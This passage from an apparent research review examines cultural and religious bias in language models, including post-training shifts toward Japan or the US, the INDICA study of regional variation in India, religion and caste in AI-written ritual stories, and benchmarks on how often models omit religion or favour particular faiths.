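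Average diversity rose from 116 to 149 places, while normalised entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65. As in the invented example, part of that fall comes from the longer list of places. Converting the figures into equivalent numbers of places removes this effect. By that measure, six of the eight models became more concentrated, but both Gemma models became more varied.

The team used OLMo to find which training stage was responsible, because its developers also publish the version from after supervised fine-tuning but before the later stages. The table shows how many answers mention each country.

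| Model | Japan: base | Japan: after fine-tuning | Japan: final | US: base | US: after fine-tuning | US: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

The biggest changes came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages mostly preserved them. Fine-tuning moved the smaller OLMo 2 model towards the United States, both Olmo 3 models towards Japan, and the larger OLMo 2 model towards both countries. These differences suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends partly on the content of the examples.

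The main weakness of the comparison is that the base and finished models were given different prompts. A base model that sees two sample answers about two different countries may continue the pattern by naming a third, which would spread its answers across more countries. When three finished OLMo models were given the base prompt as a check, they still tended to favour the United States and Japan, though the answers of the two smaller models changed more with the prompt. Missing answers are a smaller problem. The Olmo 3 base model gave no usable place for 608 questions, but Japan's share of usable answers still rose from 5% to 32% after fine-tuning.

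*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) also finds that national preferences change in post-training. The study described disputes between two countries to seven base models and their post-trained versions, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B went from neutral on China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1. In answers to open questions about culture, its mentions of China rose from 32 to 310.

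Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had a stronger US bias than their base versions, while the imbalance among countries sharing a language tended to shrink. Both changes were associated with longer lists of answers. Some of this follows from the measure, which counts a response as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it. Listing more countries therefore raises the score even if the model does not favour the United States.

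### How pretraining could still be responsible

Tracing OLMo-7B's food and clothing answers pointed to its pretraining text, which has far more documents about famous countries. This is compatible with the evidence on fine-tuning if pretraining determines what a model can write about each country and how readily each one comes up, and post-training then changes which country it names when it has a free choice.

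The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning exaggerates a ranking that already exists. The eight base models already mentioned the United States, Japan and India most. Suppose a base model names Japan a fifth of the time, more than any other country. Training that pushes it towards its most likely answer could double that share without adding any information about Japan. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* fits this explanation. It traces most of the lasting preferences to pretraining, and its total measure of bias roughly doubled during supervised fine-tuning, to 35.8%, then reached 51.5% by the end of training.

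The base version of OLMo 2 7B mentioned Japan less often than India or China, but after fine-tuning the model mentioned Japan much more often than either. Exaggeration of the base model's preferences cannot alone explain this reversal, so the examples used in fine-tuning must also have contributed.

Olmo 3 Think could have learned to favour Japan from the models that produced its fine-tuning examples, if those models already favoured it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the examples came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary Olmo 3 assistant started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its preference for Japan may be partly inherited and is not independent evidence.

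Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varied across 15 tasks, though they did not study countries. Fine-tuning on the two models' examples removed 62% of the base model's variety. The assistant version, which also learned from a broader set of examples, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The training examples therefore seem to affect both how much variety a model loses and when.

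A few training examples could have an especially large effect on which country a model picks. Sahu and colleagues found that cultural content is scarce in post-training data, and scarcest in the data used to train models to reason. If only a few fine-tuning examples involve a free choice of country, and several of them use Japan, little else in the data would counteract the resulting tendency to pick Japan.

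Bladon and Bent caution that in any of these comparisons, the base model may have a preference that the test does not detect, in which case post-training reveals the preference rather than creating it. Since OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, researchers could partly settle this by removing or rebalancing the examples that mention Japan, repeating the fine-tuning, and asking the 1,320 questions again.

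## Five regions of India and the idea of one national culture

Even when a question names a country, a model's answer may describe only part of it. India has 28 states, eight union territories and 22 official languages, and a custom that nearly everyone follows in one state may be rare in another.

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) measured how often India's regions differ. To build their collection, INDICA, they asked people from North, South, East, West and Central India the same questions about everyday life. They then tested eight models against the answers. An earlier collection, *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), has 21,853 questions spanning every state and territory. But INDICA has answers to each question from every region, so it can show whether the regions share a custom.

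### How five answers became a standard

The researchers took their subjects from the Outline of Cultural Materials, an index that anthropologists use to sort descriptions of cultures. They chose eight areas of everyday life, from food to traffic, and 18 of the index's subcategories. GPT-4 suggested topics for each subcategory, and the researchers kept 39. For each topic, they wrote a few sample questions, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and removed any that were ambiguous, repetitive or about official institutions. This left 611 questions.

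Five people from each region answered all 611 questions in their own words. Each one began with "In your region". The team recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and required them to have spent more than half their lives in the region.

An answer became the regional standard if at least four of the region's five participants gave it in some form. Two of the researchers checked each case after a preliminary judgment by GPT-4o. The 25 participants wrote 15,275 responses, which produced 1,630 regional standards out of a possible 3,055. In nearly half of the cases, too few participants from the same region agreed to set a standard. The team kept the 515 questions on which at least one region had a standard. The table shows three of them.

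| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift to new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| When shops most often offer discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Whether vehicles may have tinted windows | No | No | No | No | No |

### Fifty-two questions out of 132

All five regions had a standard answer to 132 questions, and that answer was the same in every region for 52 of them (39.4%). The regions differed, for example, on a question about games at the harvest festival. The standard answer in South India was jallikattu, in which young men try to hold on to a running bull, and in Central India it was kite flying.

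Agreement was lowest for festivals and rituals, followed by food.

| Area | Questions | All five regions agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |

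These shares are not comparable with the 39.4%, because they also count questions on which some regions had no standard. Counted the same way, the overall share is 52 out of 515, or 10%. A low share can therefore mean that regions differ from each other or that people within a region differ.

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is "predominantly regional, not national". That conclusion depends on whether one compares the regions in pairs or all five at once. Any two regions gave the same answer to between 60% and 68% of the questions for which both had a standard answer, with North and Central India agreeing the most and South and East India the least. Agreement among all five is a much stricter test, because one differing region is enough to fail it.

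The level of agreement also depends on what counts as the same answer. The researchers required exactly the same practice, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" did not match as fabrics for a celebration. GPT-4o's preliminary judgments required only one shared element. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o found agreement on 75 of 106 questions (71%), which the researchers reduced to 49 (46%). The appendix does not explain why it has 106 questions when the main text has 132.

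Small panels could also create differences by chance. Suppose that in all five regions, 70% of people gave one answer to every question and 30% gave another. Panels of five would set a standard 56% of the time, close to the 53% in the study, and the standards would all match on about 75% of the questions that had one in every region. Real questions vary in how much they divide people, and the least divisive would be the most likely to get a standard in all five regions, so identical regions should match even more often. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a match rate as low as 39%. It could explain much more of the disagreement that remains under GPT-4o's looser rule.

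Large surveys show that some customs differ by region. Pew Research Center's *Religion and food* (2021) draws on 29,999 face-to-face interviews. Among Hindus, 71% in the North said they were vegetarian, compared with 61% in the Central region, 57% in the West, 30% in the South, 19% in the Northeast and 18% in the East. The national figure for Hindus, 44%, is at least 13 percentage points from every regional figure.

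### When the question names the region

In INDICA's short-answer test, each model answered 1,630 questions, such as "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" The team asked each question 30 times and told the models to reply in one brief sentence. Gemini 3 Flash then compared each reply with the regional standard.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
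| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 65.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 68.4% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.9% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% |

The accuracy range in the paper's abstract, 13.4% to 20.9%, understates how often the models were right. The judge was told to mark a reply as only partly correct if it added anything to the standard answer, even something true. In one of the paper's examples, the standard answer was that pupils stay in one classroom while teachers move. A model gave that answer but added that some secondary schools move pupils for specialised subjects, so the judge marked it partly correct.

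The scores therefore depend on brevity as well as knowledge. Claude and Gemini had two of the three lowest shares of fully correct answers, but they also had the fewest incorrect ones. Qwen had the most fully correct answers and the most incorrect ones. When partly correct answers get half marks, all eight models score between 49.5% and 52.6%, so the test hardly separates them.

### A template for any region

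Madhusudan and colleagues read 100 of Claude's partly correct answers to identify the errors. In 89, Claude had only added material that was not in the standard. In ten, it had also left something out, and in one, it was only too vague. The researchers suggest that models lack knowledge of the region and so add details from a general template of Indian culture.

One question was about religious holidays in West India on which people avoid certain colours. The standard answer was that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. Claude mentioned the day of the new moon, periods of mourning, white at festivals, and Tuesdays and Saturdays. Another question asked which ornaments men in Central India wear every day, and the standard answer was rings. Qwen offered a chain, a wristwatch, and a ring or a thread like a mangalsutra, a necklace that married Hindu women wear.

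These additions show that a statement can be distinctive of a country but generic for a region within it. Mentioning inauspicious Tuesdays helps set India apart from a country like Canada, but it does little to set West India apart from the rest of India, where similar beliefs are common.

The template is a reasonable explanation, but the analysis does not establish it. The extra details could also come from accurate information about West India, or from an uncertain model listing several possibilities, which raises the chance that one is right. Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the models' similar scores across regions, 49% to 54% overall, as a sign of superficial knowledge everywhere. But strict grading could produce the same scores even if the models had equally good knowledge of every region. A direct test would compare a model's answers to the same question about all five regions.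 If the lists for West and East India were nearly identical while the standards differed, the model would be using a template. The team collected the necessary answers, but the paper does not report this comparison.

Comparisons between countries offer some support. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared GPT-5's estimates of norms in many societies with survey answers. Across 150 scenarios, the estimates varied between societies only 49% as much as the answers did.

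Evidence from stories is weaker. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short pieces based on a Rajasthani epic, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. On average, the pieces resembled authentic texts from their own tradition more than texts from the other two. Pieces from different traditions still had similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66, out of a maximum of 1, which Rathore takes as a sign of partial blending. But the paper does not measure how similar the authentic texts are to each other, so it is hard to tell whether 0.66 is high.

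Missing knowledge may not be the main problem. Rathore also summarises *TALES*, in which 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of AI-written stories. Yet the models correctly answered about 77% of factual questions on the same material in English. They may have learned some of the missing regional detail without using it, as with the taboos they could recognise but did not follow.

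### When the question names no region

INDICA's multiple-choice test measures whether models treat one region as the default for India, much as other studies have tested for a default country. It used the 79 questions on which the regions had given at least three different answers. Each model received the answers without region labels and chose the most appropriate one for "Indian cultural practices". If two regions shared the chosen answer, each got half the credit. The table gives averages for the eight models.

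| Region | Share of choices | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 26.9% | 1.37 times |
| North | 23.7% | 1.21 times |
| South | 18.5% | 0.88 times |
| East | 15.2% | 0.82 times |
| West | 15.0% | 0.73 times |

All eight models chose the Central and Northern answers more often than chance, and the Western answers less often. Only DeepSeek chose Eastern answers at the expected rate. The abstract's statement that models favoured Central and North India by 30% to 40% fits Central India but not North India, where the average was 21%.

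The paper reports that this pattern is highly significant for every model, but its calculation treats 30 repeats of 79 questions as about 2,370 separate choices. A model that picks jewellery once will probably pick it again, so the repeats provide little evidence about how it would answer other questions. If each model had given the same answer all 30 times, the proper test statistic would be a thirtieth of the reported one. The largest would then be 7.0, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the usual level. The eight models' agreement is some reassurance, but they all answered the same 79 questions and were probably trained on similar text.

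An even split may also not be the right standard. If someone asks about India as a whole, the custom that most Indians follow is a sensible answer, and the regions have unequal populations. Uttar Pradesh, which some maps place in the north and others in the center, has about a sixth of the country's people. A fairer benchmark would weight each answer by the number of people who live where it is the custom. But a model that always gave the majority's answer would never mention other customs.

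Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the preference partly to Hindi, which has far more text online than languages of the South and East such as Kannada, Odia and Assamese. This is plausible, but the questions were in English, and the paper does not measure how often English text about India describes each region. The paper also cites the influence of Bollywood, which it places in North and Central India, but the industry is based in Mumbai, in the region the models chose least.

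Models can also overlook eastern India by using details from Bangladesh when they write in Bengali, a language of both places. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), models adapted mathematics word problems for a teacher in India whose pupils learn in Bengali. When the Bengali versions mentioned a currency, it was Bangladesh's taka in 77 of 101 cases. One version replaced a Western song with the national anthem of Bangladesh.

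### Can five people represent the South?

Five participants per region is a small panel, but anthropologists have shown that small panels can work. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a mathematical model that infers the right answers to questions about a culture from the pattern of agreement among the people asked. On familiar topics, it gave good results with as few as four people. The model assumes that they answer independently and that they share a culture, meaning that each question has one correct answer for all of them.

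INDICA's regions may not meet that last condition. Its South includes Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, which have different main languages, cuisines and festivals. Jallikattu is chiefly a custom of Tamil Nadu, so calling it South Indian repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of calling it Indian. The paper does not report which states the participants came from, so the Southern standard might mostly reflect one state. INDICA also has no separate category for the Northeast.

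If 57% of Hindus in the West are vegetarian, five chosen at random would make "vegetarian" the standard under the four-out-of-five rule 29% of the time, and "not vegetarian" 11% of the time. In the remaining 60% of cases there would be no standard, even though the region's division over vegetarianism is the most accurate description of it.

Online recruitment narrows the panel further. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific may favour English speakers with good internet access and that rural customs may differ. Each participant also filled in 41 forms, for $8 an hour. The forms took 20 to 67 minutes each, or about 14 to 46 hours in total. Tired people write short answers, and when those answers are the standard for comparison, a model's reply can more easily contain something extra.

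People may also report the respectable custom instead of the usual one. Natrajan and Jacob (2018), in *‘Provincialising’ Vegetarianism*, argue that social pressure leads Indians to overstate how vegetarian they are. The three large surveys they compared put vegetarians at 23% to 37% of the population, but they judge the true figure to be closer to 20%.

### What "people in India" can mean

A claim that people in a country do something might mean that most of them do, that most people in every region do, or only that the custom is well known somewhere in the country. "Indians are vegetarian" is false of most Indians but true of most Hindus in the North. Raters who are asked in experiments whether such a sentence is "generally true" have to choose a meaning themselves, so some of their disagreement may come from people who are each right about their own region.

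The error can be presenting a regional custom as national, as in "Indians fly kites at the harvest festival", or applying a national figure to a region. Natrajan and Jacob object to describing India by "meaningless averages". In one of their surveys, for example, fewer than 5% of people in Assam, West Bengal and Kerala were vegetarian, compared with over 75% in Haryana, Rajasthan and Punjab.

Regional stereotypes can be as misleading as national ones. Natrajan and Jacob point out that the South is known for its vegetarian meals and Delhi and Punjab for kebabs and chicken tikka, yet vegetarians are more common in the North and West. A model that replaced "Indian food" with each region's most famous food could describe who eats meat less accurately than before.

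INDICA also suggests that some bland answers about large countries result from asking about the whole country. If a sentence has to be true in all five regions, "people in India celebrate the harvest" qualifies, but a sentence about flying kites or taming bulls at the festival does not. A sentence that names the place can be both true and specific, as in "In Tamil Nadu, some villages hold jallikattu at the harvest festival".

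No single geographic level suits every custom. A rule on tinted windows can be national, a harvest game may belong to one state, and differences can matter even within one people. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* separates its questions by two Nigerian states, Imo and Ebonyi. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,132 questions about 13 French regions and found that models knew some regions better than others. To rate how regional each question was, they had a model consider whether the answer would change if the question named a different French region. A question whose answer stayed the same could not get the top rating. The same check works on sentences about India. If replacing "India" with "Tamil Nadu" or "Punjab" changes whether a sentence is true, the sentence should name a smaller place.

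## Religions in ritual stories, advice and opinion

Customs differ by religion even within the same place. A Hindu family and a Muslim family on the same street in Lucknow may speak the same language and use the same market, but they hold different weddings and funerals. A prompt that names only an Indian state leaves the family's religion up to the model.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested which families appeared in stories by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model wrote 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Odisha.

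### Clues in the stories

Half of the prompts asked only for a 500-word story about, say, a birth ritual from Rajasthan. The other half also asked for the main characters' caste where relevant. (Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, Hindu in origin but also common among other Indians.) Every prompt had three versions, and the team collected 100 stories from each:

- The basic version started a new conversation each time, so the model had no record of its earlier stories.
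- The second version listed the earlier stories and asked for "another story".
- The third version listed them and asked for "a different story".

The team avoided asking for a different religion, because the model would simply have supplied one, and its own tendencies would have stayed hidden.

The researchers identified a story's religion from details such as its rituals, gods, sacred texts and places of worship. In one story, a baby in Varanasi wears a golden ornament across his forehead and eats his first solid food at a ceremony called annaprasana, while his grandfather reads from the Vedas. The researchers labelled this story Hindu because of the ceremony, the ornament and the Vedas. They also treated prasad, food that Hindu temples give out after prayers, as a sign of Hinduism, and a mosque as a sign that a story was Muslim.

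Most food and clothing indicates religion less clearly. Another story mentioned prayers, gods and sattu, a flour made from roasted cereals, but nothing that clearly belonged to one religion. The researchers labelled about 8% of stories uncertain and generally left them out of the analysis. Some of these stories may have been about Muslim or Christian families but included no obvious sign of their faith.

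### Asking for another story

In all four states and for all three rituals, the basic prompts produced a higher share of Hindu stories than the Hindu share of the population in the 2011 census. Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, were nearly absent from the stories. In Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, asking for another or a different story did little to change this.

The repeated requests did reduce the share of Hindu stories in Odisha, where tribal peoples are 22% of the population. Many of the new stories described "tribal" rituals. Few were Muslim, but this is at most a minor failing because Muslims are only about 2% of the state's population.

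The added variety was shallow. The stories described rituals as tribal without naming a tribe, and they tended to present death as a natural event to celebrate with music and dance. Odisha also had the most rituals that the researchers classed as invented. These appeared in 96 stories, compared with 26 for Uttar Pradesh. A few of them may be real, since the customs of small communities are often poorly documented.

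Repeated requests changed the characters' caste more than their religion. India's government sorts disadvantaged castes and tribes into categories for affirmative action, and everyone else is "General" caste. In the basic birth stories, the General-caste share of characters exceeded the General-caste share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. After a request for another story, it fell below the population share in Odisha and Rajasthan but stayed above it in the other two states.

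The wedding stories had an oddity of their own. Couples came from different caste categories far more often than in real life, where many families object to such marriages. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may pick the two castes independently, in which case

expected share of mixed couples = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃),

where each p is one caste category's share of the population, leaving out tribal groups. With invented shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, the result is 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.16, or 62%. The rates in the stories largely fitted this calculation. A model that works this way is filling caste names into a stock wedding, with no account of how caste affects who marries whom.

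### Does the majority take everything?

Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a model writes about the majority group even more often than its training text does. If nine tenths of the training text on weddings in Uttar Pradesh were about Hindus, a model that matched this proportion would write about someone else one time in ten, while a model that always followed the majority never would. The researchers think GPT-4 Turbo is closer to the second model, because plenty of text about Indian Muslims exists online. They conclude that more varied training text might not be enough to correct the bias.

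The experiment can't confirm this, because OpenAI does not publish its training text and nobody knows what share of the text on Indian rituals is about Muslims. The team also used the default randomness setting, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, so any exaggeration of the Hindu majority must already be in those probabilities. Post-training could have caused the exaggeration, as it seems to have caused other models' preference for Japan.

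The wording of the prompts may also be a cause. A request for a ritual "from the state of Rajasthan" suggests one typical of the state. The aqiqah, a sacrifice that many Muslims make after a birth, is known from Morocco to Indonesia, so it is a less obvious answer than a local Hindu ceremony. A prompt about a family in Rajasthan who have just had a baby would avoid this problem, but the team did not try one.

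### Everyday questions and "omissive bias"

The ritual stories show which religion a model writes about when religion is almost certain to come up. Whether the model mentions religion at all, favours one faith over another, or describes a faith's practices correctly are separate questions. For example, a model could know every rule of the Ramadan fast and still never suggest prayer to a grieving Muslim.

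*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mention religion without being asked. The researchers define omissive bias as a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. This is close to erasure, which also depends on what an answer should have included. They belong to a consortium of Brigham Young University (BYU), Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, which have Latter-day Saint, Baptist, Catholic and Jewish affiliations.

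The AllFaith benchmark, published in May 2026, has 150 questions about matters such as grief, addiction, marriage and honesty. None of the questions mentions religion. Typical examples are "How can I find my meaning in life?" and a question about whether friends may lie to each other. Twenty-seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question once, with no information about the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each answer for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders, and even a passing mention in a list earned full credit.

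Only 8.4% of the answers contained such a reference. Most models were close to 10%, although Grok 4.20 mentioned religion much more often.

For comparison, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions from a set of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, using a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives the results for three themes, apparently based on 14 of the models.

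| Theme | Questions | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 10 | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 14 | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 16 | 45% | 5% |

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than for practical ones, such as how to cope with grief. *JaleesBench* (2026), a later benchmark of AI systems as spiritual companions, repeats this conclusion. But Wingate and colleagues' paper contradicts itself. Its results section, in agreement with the table, puts grief among the themes with the most mentions of religion and questions about worldview and ethics among those with the fewest. Its discussion, which uses different categories, puts grief among the lowest. There are also only ten questions on grief, so a single question on which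 every model mentions religion would raise that theme's rate by ten percentage points. The contrast between abstract and practical questions is therefore unproven.

### How much of the gap comes from the design

The 150 questions are those in the larger set on which models and people differed most, so their average gap is wider than the average across the full set. Suppose half of people expect religion in the answers to each of three questions, and models mention it 0%, 10% and 50% of the time. The average gap is 30 points, but it rises to 45 if only the two questions with the widest gaps are kept. Chance adds to the effect, because each question had only about 33 human ratings and one answer per model.

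An earlier filter had a similar effect. Most of the questions came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A language model searched 1.2 million candidates for questions that probably could not be answered well without mentioning religion or spirituality. The questions were therefore chosen partly for the relevance that the survey was meant to establish. The 8.4% does not estimate how often models mention religion when people ask for advice in general.

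Another 41 questions came from religious sources. Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of them, and Protestant, Jewish and Catholic contributors supplied the other 15. Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist organisations supplied none. According to Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed David Wingate in 2026, the idea for the consortium came from the Latter-day Saint church.

The survey has weaknesses too. Its instructions introduced the items as "ethical, moral or religious questions", which may have prompted people to think about religion. They also described a conversation between two ordinary people and did not mention an AI assistant. Someone may expect a neighbour to talk about God without wanting software to do so. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe", and more religious people gave higher ratings, so the same survey in Sweden or Nigeria would probably set a different standard.

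A common expectation is also not always a good guide to what an answer should contain. By the paper's measure, 65% of people expected the answer to "How old is the universe?" to refer to religion. GPT-5.4 replied that it is about 13.8 billion years old and explained how scientists know, an answer few users would find incomplete.

The models' low scores are more striking because the scoring gives full credit for any mention, which should favour them. But the judge may have been stricter than the rules. One example that received a zero suggests talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", and a spiritual adviser sounds like a religious leader. The scoring also ignores which religion a model mentions, so a model could get a perfect score by recommending a priest every time. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites earlier research in which models drew disproportionately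 on Abrahamic traditions, which include Judaism, Christianity and Islam, when answering moral dilemmas.

Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.26. Because this figure includes every question, not just those with the widest gaps, it is better evidence that models do not bring up religion where people most expect it. It may still be too low, because people gave most questions similar ratings, and a correlation is hard to detect when one measure barely varies.

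Current models probably seldom mention religion in personal advice unless the user does, though the size of this effect is uncertain. The omission is not evidence of hostility, and Wingate and colleagues do not interpret it as anti-religious bias, although BYU announced that all major models "ignore faith".

### Is a secular default neutral?

Wingate and colleagues argue that secular advice is itself a position. An assistant that recommends a therapist, a friend or a good book, but never a rabbi or an imam, treats secular life as the unmarked case, the norm that goes unstated. The researchers note that at least three quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, and fear that constantly omitting religion will gradually remove it from public discussion. In the interview with Sinai and Synapses, Wingate added that a congregation can offer a lonely person human company.

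People who prefer the secular default can cite the same diversity of belief. DZ Kalman, the interviewer, described the usual approach in Silicon Valley as letting the religions cancel out. A model that brings up religion only after a user mentions a faith doesn't have to choose between the Bible and the Quran. Wingate and colleagues accept that companies may reasonably worry about seeming to preach. Secular advice is also useful to more people, since a believer can benefit from a therapist but an atheist has little use for advice to pray. *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, an article on the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, also raises doubts about whether people should take such questions to AI at all.

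The disagreement is partly about whether a model should be neutral only among religions or also between believers and non-believers. Leaving religion out treats Hinduism and Islam alike, but it gives non-believers a full answer at once while believers have to ask for the rest. That is a small burden for someone who thinks to ask. Wingate's preferred remedy is a closing sentence that offers to add religious perspectives. This seems sensible after advice on grief, but would be tiresome after every answer about the age of the universe.

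AI companies may never have chosen the secular default. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave. The researchers suggest that the models' omission of religion emerged from training, perhaps because training rewards therapeutic and step-by-step advice.

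### Joining and leaving a faith

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), members of the same consortium, tested whether models favour some religions over others. A simulated user said they had belonged to one faith all their life but felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 options included several branches of Christianity and Islam, along with atheism and agnosticism. Each of 20 models answered for all 182 ordered pairs, so the team could compare answers about moving from Judaism to Buddhism with answers about the reverse.

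GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). In a check on 28 answers, 88% of its scores were within a point of the average of six human raters. For each religion the team then computed

preference = (average score for joining) − (average score for leaving).

If a model's answers averaged 5.0 for joining a faith and 3.8 for leaving it, the preference would be +1.2. Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism had the highest values, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. Similar values can come from different advice, as the table shows.

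| Religion or belief | Joining | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Encouraged by nearly all models | Roughly neutral |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Discouraged | Encouraged |
| Atheism, agnosticism | Encouraged | Encouraged more |
| Buddhism | Models disagree | Models disagree |

Buddhism looks balanced on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and others disfavoured it. For nine of the 14 options, fewer than three quarters of the models agreed on a direction. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of faith, and most other models tended to encourage it.

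Atheism's low position shows why mentioning religion and favouring a religion need separate tests. The same families of models that left God out of their advice on grief were, on average, more supportive of users leaving atheism than of users joining it, so omitting God doesn't necessarily show a preference for atheism.

Unequal answers may be fair, since some religions do not seek converts and some demand much more of members and their families than others, so sensible advice would differ. When a Jewish user was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and of the psychological toll of leaving later. Israelsen and colleagues do not decide whether such differences amount to bias. Wingate calls the unevenness a form of bias, arguing that one could list grievances about any religion. Settling the matter would require checking whether the warnings are accurate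 and whether the models leave out equally serious facts about the faiths they favour. The prompt also included a request for the model's thoughts, which invites an opinion that a more neutral question might not.

Wingate suspects that the internet contains a lot of hostile writing about Jehovah's Witnesses and that nobody has corrected for it. Developers have given more attention to Islam. In a 2021 study that Israelsen and colleagues cite, 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. Such crude associations have become rarer, but *MIRAGE* (2026) found that anti-Muslim bias persists in six leading models. When the models made decisions as agents, their treatment of matched cases with identical evidence differed by 9 to 22 percentage points. The difference was largest when they summarised refugees' claims.

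### Religious opinion in Asia

A model can also misjudge what believers think. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published in March 2026, compared models with Pew Research Center surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. They gave each model the survey questions and recorded the probability it assigned to every answer option. One of their three measures, averaged over all questions, is

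representativeness = 1 − (distance between the model's answers and people's answers) ÷ (number of options − 1).

The distance is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other. Suppose people answering a question about the importance of prayer choose its four options 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the time. If a model gives those options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the distance is 0.55 steps and the score is 1 − 0.55 ÷ 3, or 0.82. A model that gave every option 25% would still score 0.65, so small differences between high scores matter.

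The table gives the scores of the two main models as percentages.

| Questions about | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Religion | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| Demographics, such as age and income | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| Other subjects | 92.8 | 89.5 |

The distance from public opinion was about twice as large for religion as for politics. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographics than on religion, and Gemini did slightly worse on other subjects, although the paper describes religion as the lowest for both models. The other two measures, which the paper treats as primary, showed almost no disadvantage for religion and, for Gemini, a small advantage. The team counted a question as religious only if it contained the word "religion" or "religious", so a question about karma or prayer could fall into another group.

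Asking in the local language sometimes brought models' answers closer to public opinion. Gemma 3 12B's answers about religion in Sri Lanka were about 31% closer in Sinhala than in English on one measure, but only 4% closer on another. Telling a model that it was a citizen of the country also helped. All the models are small or dated, so the scores may not apply to current assistants.

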